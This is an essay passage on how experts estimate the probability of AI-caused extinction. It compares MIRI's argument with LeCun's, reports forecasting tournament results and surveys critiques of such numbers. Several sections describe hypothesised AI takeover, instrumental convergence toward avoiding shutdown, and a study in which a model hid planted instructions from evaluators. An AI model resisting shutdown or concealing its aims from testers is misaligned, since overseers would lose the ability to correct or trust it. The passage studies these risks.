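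They were right if the headline figure is meant to be a P(doom). Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%, while the ordinary mean is about 10%. Across many such cases, half with each risk, about 10% would end in disaster, so 10% is the probability to bet on. The geometric mean also falls to zero if a single value is zero, even if every other value is close to 100%.

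Bates's spread is still worth knowing. A person torn between 0.1% and 20% and a person confident of 10% would both report a P(doom) of about 10%, but the first has much more reason to fund research into which figure is right before anyone builds the system.

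## Why some estimates are near certainty and others near zero

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can turn moderate disagreements about each one into a large disagreement about the overall risk, but it doesn't explain why one careful person gives a premise 90% and another gives it 5%. People at the two extremes disagree about what a superintelligent system would aim for and whether humanity could recover from getting those aims wrong.

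### The case for near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks their claim into four parts that must all be true. Two of these are that current techniques can reach superintelligence and that the first lethal failure is final.

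The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, makes the same case in a shorter document. Bensinger and colleagues report there that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This estimate is conditional, so someone who accepted it but thought governments had an even chance of stopping the work, and thereby removing the danger, would have an overall P(doom) of about 45%.

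The argument starts with how developers make AI systems. They write a learning procedure that adjusts a huge number of internal values until the system's outputs score well. The book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, sums this up as "grown, not crafted". Nobody writes the system's aims, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Bensinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. In the same way, a trained system may pursue something that went along with high scores in training rather than what its developers wanted, and the difference may show only once the system is clever enough to have new options.

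One objection is that a machine has no wants. Gowers raised it with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a recorded conversation that was never released, and he now thinks specialists have long had answers to the arguments he made then. MIRI replies that a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. The chess program Stockfish feels nothing, but it changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and keeps trying to win. A system that could run a long project in the real world would need the same persistence.

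A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged and controls more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, because they might switch it off or because they use land and energy that it needs.

MIRI argues that engineers can't make superintelligence safe by their usual method of letting things fail and then fixing them, because people might not get a second attempt with a system powerful enough to take over. It also thinks current methods are inadequate, because training changes how a system behaves without showing what it aims for, and penalising suspicious reasoning may only teach the system to hide it. Bensinger and colleagues cite a January 2024 experiment at Anthropic, in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them secret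 during evaluations. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can hide an aim from its testers, but not that it would acquire such an aim by itself.

### The case for near zero

Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, thinks that whether AI is dangerous depends on how people design it. He argues that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, not because they are intelligent, and that a machine has only the drives its designers give it. He proposes systems that choose each action by how well it serves objectives people have set, within guardrails the system cannot remove. He expects engineers to make these systems safe by refining them over many years, as they did with jet engines. He also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence, so he considers their faults weak evidence about the machines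 that eventually reach it.

LeCun's argument is stronger for the systems engineers could build than for the ones they are building. The most capable current systems come from the training process that worries MIRI, and MIRI thinks nobody can reliably give a system a chosen objective. His low estimate therefore depends on developers switching to a different design before anyone builds superintelligence.

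The base-rate argument relies on humans having existed for roughly 300,000 years without dying out. From that record alone, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, would give a probability of extinction in the next 75 years of about 75 in 300,000, or 0.025%. People also live in so many places and conditions that a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors.

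But humans never faced a more intelligent competitor in those 300,000 years. People who worry about AI prefer to look at what happened to other species when humans arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents. That comparison gives a much higher figure, though not near certainty, since many species survived. The estimate depends far more on the choice of comparison than on the arithmetic.

Other people give low estimates because they see AI as an ordinary technology that will spread slowly, a view the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised in 2025 as "normal technology". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes similar views as the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, without overturning the economic and political order. Self-driving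 cars are a common example of slow adoption, because learning to handle the last few unusual situations took far longer than early demonstrations suggested. Robots may also lag behind software, and companies take years to reorganise around a new tool.

Some sceptics also doubt that AI systems could improve themselves rapidly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews their work, including David Thorstad's, and mentions diminishing returns and physical limits. It cites Roman Yampolskiy, among others, on such limits, and his P(doom) is above 99%, so someone can doubt that self-improvement will be fast and still expect catastrophe.

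Some optimists also expect AI to protect humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides, found five who argued that superintelligent AI would solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. That argument supports a lower estimate of the total risk of extinction, but not a lower P(doom).

### Whether anyone gets a second try

The arguments for low estimates all depend on people having time to correct what goes wrong. LeCun expects engineers to refine their designs over years. Others argue that survivors of a disaster would rebuild, or that slow adoption would mean early accidents happen while AI still controls little. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people will correct many failures of weaker systems. The two sides disagree about whether the first serious failure of a superintelligent system would be final, with no usable warning.

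The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that weaker systems will fail first and researchers will learn from those failures. In the comments on the MIRI document by Bensinger and colleagues, one reader argued that three years of work on near-human systems before superintelligence would make a takeover look three times less likely, reducing a 90% estimate to 30%. Another commenter doubted that anyone could model such a period with much confidence. If no one can, that is a reason to be less sure of doom as well as survival.

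The best reply to the optimists is that practice on weak systems helps only if its lessons carry over to strong ones. Bensinger and colleagues compare such practice to testing whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a failed jet engine and change the next one, but if a superintelligent system behaved well only until nobody could stop it, no one would be left to investigate.

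The evidence so far does little to decide between the high and low estimates. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the case for doom with the record from 2023 to November 2025 and found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that proved intractable. But MIRI says that many of the problems it fears don't appear in weaker systems, so it would have expected much the same record. Critics object that this shields MIRI's view from contrary evidence, and one critique listed on 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". People with high estimates can answer this objection by naming observations that would lower their estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of them to do in 2023.

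### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

After the institute's 2022 tournament, some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

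The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The sceptics read arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

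An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That definition excluded an AI takeover in which most people survive but have no power.

| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
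| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The discussions caused little of the small convergence in the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. A reader of the institute's summary noticed one exception. When the sceptics listed the concerned group's arguments, they left out that group's own first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

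The participants also estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. If the two groups had disagreed only about how hard it is to kill the last survivors, these figures should have been close. The ratio between them is smaller than for existential catastrophe, but it is still 32 to 1.

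### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The table gives the medians. The starting estimates of the risk were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

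| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
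| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

An agreed solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the concerned participants' worry, but they thought it unlikely. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would raise the sceptics' estimates about tenfold, but theoretical progress on alignment would not affect them. Neither faster economic growth, which people often debate as a sign of danger, nor a US law requiring tests before deployment made a difference to the median member of either group.

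The crux in the first row would do the most to bring the two sides together. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find those abilities in a leading model by the end of 2030. Learning the answer would still close only about 5% of the gap on average. Most of that would come from a negative result, which would lower the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 22.8%. A positive result would leave the median at 25%, because some of the group thought it would mean danger was closer and others took it as a sign that testing works.

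The effects are this small partly because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is a 20% chance they will move to 1%, because that chance alone would put their present estimate at 0.2% or higher. A confident sceptic therefore can't expect to change their mind much, whatever the question.

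The estimates are also unstable. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two events, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After they spent about an hour on a similar version, the median was 17%, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. At that level, the event was mildly reassuring rather than a reason for alarm.

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether the experts it already trusted would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own estimates at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs. Most participants probably assumed that experts whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons, but didn't assume this of the other side's experts.

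In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find better forecasting questions. Each person named events that would change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then further events that would matter if those happened, forming a branching tree. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged how informative they were. The researchers then compared some of these questions' scores with those of popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

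For events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question overall was about AI causing deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34%, where 100% means learning whether the extinction happens, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people on those websites usually ask about events that interest them for their own sake, not as clues to extinction.

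The study also found that superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the experts cared about both those and alignment. This resembles the pattern in the adversarial collaboration, but it's weak confirmation because the same institute ran both projects with small groups. Because all the experts were very worried and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, the study can't show whether the difference comes from forecasting skill, professional training or the level of worry.

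### The next thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But when the institute asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to develop slowly, and societies to hold back some systems they could deploy.

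That difference of 405 years is consistent with the disagreement about whether people would get a second try. People will have many chances to fix mistakes if AI takes centuries to go from doing most mental work to controlling events, but they may have none if it takes only a few years.

Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

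| Median probability of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' median estimates for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because the medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less over longer horizons and about a wider range of harms. Which change matters more depends on how one measures disagreement. At the end of the project, the groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Widening the outcome while keeping the same date reduces that factor to less than 5, and then extending the horizon reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, widening the outcome increases the gap from 20 to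 27, and extending the horizon then reduces it to 10.

Sceptics who give a low P(doom) for this century can still be quite concerned about the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

The groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this also explains why the concerned group made long theoretical arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it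 would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

### Familiarity and concern

Another explanation for low estimates is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments for high ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, with a response rate of about 10%. Their answers fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that its risks are overstated and that someone can always switch it off. The other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

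Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was larger for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Among people familiar with the term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

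Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But as in Grace's survey, the concern may have come before the familiarity. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who would be both familiar with the terms and concerned, and they could produce much of the modest correlation between the two by themselves. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other powerful technologies. Their opinions barely changed, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of his explanation. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger test. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the case for high risk, yet their final estimate was 0.12%.

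## Whether such a probability can be estimated at all

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration may have failed to persuade each other because neither group had much evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes that case. It describes three ways a forecaster could convince a doubter: counting how often similar events have happened, deducing the probability from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

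They object to governments acting on such forecasts, not to making them as an academic exercise, and they largely agree that a one-off event can have a probability. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and they think an AI researcher's 10% estimate of existential risk should face the same scrutiny. A government that stops companies from releasing open models, for example, disadvantages people who benefit from those models. In their view, it should justify this with a reason those people could be expected to accept, rather than a stranger's guess.

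### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. For car accidents, the choice of class might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

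Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that nuclear war has no good reference class either. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use to forecasting a modern American presidential election from the elections held before 1804. Governments still have to plan for nuclear war. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also describes its question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. It jumped to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion and two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade.

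The Ukraine example doesn't help her much, because Russia had attacked its neighbours before and forecasters could track its troops. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind. The nuclear comparison is stronger, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A poor reference class makes an estimate very uncertain without making it arbitrary. But an estimate based on humanity's long survival would be very different from one based on the extinction of large mammals, and past frequencies can't show which comparison is better.

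### A tested theory

Existential risks generally can't be calculated, and asteroids are the main exception. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between energy and frequency to estimate how often larger, unseen impacts occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments behave.

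The nearest equivalent for AI is a chain of premises like Carlsmith's. Safety engineers use a more elaborate version called a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident. An AND gate means several failures must happen together, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. For a nuclear plant, engineers can estimate many of the probabilities in the tree from records of how often a type of pump or valve has failed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that AI researchers have become better at developing scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores pathways to catastrophe but warns that its scores have no calibrated relationship to a probability.

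Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no tested theory produces a P(doom). But an untested theory can rule some answers out. For instance, a takeover by superintelligence can't be more likely than superintelligence itself. Researchers can also test individual steps in such a theory, such as whether a model hides an aim from its evaluators. These tests give people a reason to change one of the numbers used to calculate P(doom), though they don't determine P(doom) itself.

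### Judgment and track records

Without frequencies or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the wide range of answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Among the AI experts alone, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the participants' written reasons looked like ordinary speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

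The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities based on judgment in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a politician's impeachment a 17% chance, it doesn't use a formula, but the events it rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader would do better using its number than one chosen at random. Alexander sees no reason to call such a number anything but the chance of the event.

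That answers people who think unique events can't have probabilities, but it doesn't show that Samotsvety's skill extends to extinction. In the tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster with a good record could still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, but G never reports less than 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. G's average score barely suffers, because few questions concern such rare events and each overstatement has little effect on it. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G.

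The trillion figure depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both similarly, and around 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. Suppose G gave 1% to 300 independent events that each had a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none would happen, but if G's figures were right, about three would be expected and the chance of none would be only 5%. A test could therefore reveal a habit of overestimating rare events, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it undetectable. But nobody has such a record for AI, and someone who judges rare floods well might still exaggerate the danger from AI.

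### What survivors can observe

No one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so the record can contain only forecasts that failed or are still open. Shendruk remarks that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Any surviving society would have the same record, whether its forecasters were cranks or had reasonably warned of a 10% risk.

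Alexander reasons that the world has gone on for eons without being destroyed, so anyone should start with a low estimate of the risk. But this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, because humans could not have found themselves in a world that had already been destroyed. On one view, their survival is therefore no evidence about how dangerous the past was.

The philosopher John Leslie imagines a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. On that reasoning, humanity's survival so far is evidence of safety, even though we could not have observed our own extinction.

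The dispute makes little difference for moderate estimates, because even on Leslie's reasoning survival only slightly favours a very low forecast over one of 10%. But if one person gives extinction within ten years a 99% chance and another gives it 1%, surviving the decade favours the second forecast by 99 to 1 on that reasoning. People who predicted near-certain doom by a date that then passed would therefore have to explain why their forecast failed, while someone who had said 10% could reasonably keep a similar estimate. On either view, past survival is weak evidence about superintelligence, because superintelligence has not existed yet.

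### The criticism of autumn 2026

After Hubinger's post, critics turned from the method behind such numbers to their effect on an audience. Shendruk called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that an expert's reputation stands in for the missing data. She thought averaging many experts' estimates didn't help, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. Gold contrasted alignment researchers with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. He thought it reasonable to explain how AI could go wrong and to warn people, but irresponsible to attach a percentage.

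Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, also made a political criticism, writing that company leaders quote a chance of apocalypse and then present themselves as the only people who can prevent it. He noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes the risk is above zero but has "never known how to put an exact number" on it.

Some people who give these estimates agree with much of this. Hinton told CNN that such figures are only a "gut feeling", according to Axios. In a BBC interview quoted by Harford, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

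Harford asked what the forecasts were for. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He described a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether the machines would be mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew P(doom) was exactly 7% still wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses or runaway systems.

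*In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a way into that conversation, since hearing it prompts people to ask why. This defence works when people can ask, but few readers of a post with 150 million views can. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepts that the public has good reason to feel misled. Most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from an established procedure. A client would be angry if a financial adviser gave their portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing.

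Valentine suggests telling people that no good model exists and that researchers disagree on basic assumptions, then giving the number. But newspapers will quote the number alone. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids that problem but loses the estimate, and quoting a survey replaces the speaker's own view with other people's. The criticism that such numbers carry false authority is a good reason to state where a number came from, but it doesn't show that forming one was a mistake.

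### Guesses that nobody states

People who refuse to give a probability still have to act. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make claims about the risk. They want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. She asks how much it would increase. One of their readers similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

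A policy can imply a probability. Suppose a safety programme would cost the world $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a government values each of 8.2 billion lives at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about 0.012%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the programme would remove less than a tenth of it, even if it has never discussed either belief.

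Stating a guess as a number also lets other people check it. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand makes the present risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Hickman also calls the increase from one in a million to one in a thousand tenfold, when it is a thousandfold. Readers can spot both mistakes only because she used numbers.

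Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge that they are guessing too by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, so a government needs a better justification for a ban than for leaving things alone. Someone could accept this principle about legitimate government and still believe the risk is high. But the principle becomes harder to accept as the possible harm grows, because the people who would die if nobody acted have not consented to dying either.

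Another reader of their essay raised a difficulty for both sides. To know how much a policy would change the risk, a policymaker must estimate the risk without it. For asteroids, that means assuming nobody deflects one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

The simplest way to avoid claiming too much precision is to give a range. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gives its estimate to two decimal places, although Robins's figure had been 3.38% about a year earlier. By contrast, Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, gave a range of 5% to 50%, according to Wright. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports an interview in which Hinton said the chance of AI taking control was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could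 agree on that.

The formal version of a range is an imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. Its meaning can be defined by bets on a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. Someone with a precise credence of 10% would buy the ticket for less than 10 cents and sell it for more. Someone whose set runs from 1% to 20% would buy below 1 cent, sell above 20 cents, and do neither in between. Someone who instead thought 1% and 20% were equally likely to be right would average them to a precise 10.5%.

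Alexander thinks single numbers are enough. He gives heads a 50% probability both on a fair coin and on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and says anyone can ask how much evidence is behind a number. He even says that a person with no knowledge at all should give a 50% probability to AI destroying the world. But that figure comes from dividing the future into two outcomes. If the same person divided it into extinction, disempowerment and neither, each would get a third. An imprecise probability avoids the need to choose between those divisions.

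Using a set of probabilities makes some decisions harder, though. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk, and someone's set runs from 1% to 20%, so the safeguard removes between 0.5 and 10 percentage points. The safeguard is worth adopting at every probability in the set if its side effects are as bad as a 0.1-point risk of catastrophe, and at none if they are as bad as a 15-point risk. If they are as bad as a 3-point risk, it is worth adopting only if the original risk is above 6%, so the person needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst probability in the set. Choosing that rule means deciding how cautious to be, which more evidence can't settle.

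Very wide sets of probabilities also narrow slowly as evidence comes in. If Hinton's 1% to 99% were such a set, and researchers found evidence ten times more likely in a world where AI takes over than in one where it doesn't, the set would then run from 9% to 99.9%. Someone who started with every probability between 0 and 100% could never narrow the range this way.

Some uncertainty can't be expressed as a range of probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In the second, radical uncertainty, they can't even think of all the events. A careful range for five known routes to disaster leaves out a sixth that nobody has imagined, and nobody can use a model to calculate the probability that the model omits something important.

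### Smaller harms as evidence

Forecasters can check their predictions about disasters that people survive. Harford saw this as an advantage of AIRO, the dashboard of AI forecasts, because smaller losses can be observed and might help in estimating larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI's measurable effects, provided that the question's definitions match its apparent meaning. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, to which forecasters gave a 96% probability. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in three subjects, so Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it has little relevance to policy.

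The AI Incident Database, which Shendruk cites, already holds data on small harms, with more than 1,600 recorded incidents, including near misses. In principle, someone could extend a trend from small incidents to large ones, as astronomers do for asteroids, but the result would depend heavily on the shape of the trend. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 100 people happened ten times a year. An accident large enough to kill everyone would happen about once in 8 million years if each tenfold increase in deaths made accidents ten times rarer, but about once in 600 years if each increase made them only three times rarer.

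The method also assumes that the same process causes small and large disasters. That is plausible for misuse, because a failed attempt to start a pandemic may resemble a successful one. It is much less plausible for a system that behaves well until it can take over, because such a system might cause no small disasters first. Good forecasts of small harms would therefore improve estimates of some routes to catastrophe, but would barely improve estimates of the one that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

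### Eight million expected lives

The value of reducing the risk doesn't depend on how high it is. Gowers used this kind of calculation to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

The answer is the same whether the risk falls from 20% to 19.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, but the starting level limits how large a reduction is possible. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the mathematicians would have to eliminate more than a quarter of it to achieve a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If it is less than 0.01%, as LeCun estimates, they could not reduce it by that much.

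The 0.1 is also a guess, and probably a harder one than P(doom), because it requires knowing what the institute will discover and whether anyone will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. The comparison fits people who count every human who might ever be born, because the stakes are then so large that almost any probability would justify acting. It fits Gowers's example less well, because he counts only people alive now. If the institute actually lowered P(doom) by one in a billion, it would save about eight lives in expectation, and the same money might save more elsewhere.

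### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Other industries decide in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

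The nuclear limits can be compared with extinction risk because extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the risk of extinction. The table shows four estimates, each divided evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Average per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | Over 1% | Over 100 times as high | Over 10,000 times |
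| Hinton, 10% in 20 years | 0.5% | 50 times | 5,000 times |
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 4 times | About 400 times |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | Half | About 50 times |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is well above the level British regulators would call broadly acceptable, which works out to a risk of about 0.007% by 2100. The estimate falls in the middle band, where a plant's operator would have to keep adding safeguards. So people who disagree by a factor of a hundred could still agree that AI companies should do more than they would for an ordinary product.

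Killing everyone is also worse than killing one person, so a limit for extinction should arguably be stricter. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 0.1% a year. Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of harm.

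These comparisons leave out the benefits. A reactor's electricity could come from another source, whereas supporters of advanced AI expect it to cure diseases and perhaps prevent other catastrophes. Aircraft engineers can also test parts thousands of times to show that a design meets its limit, but nobody can test superintelligence this way.

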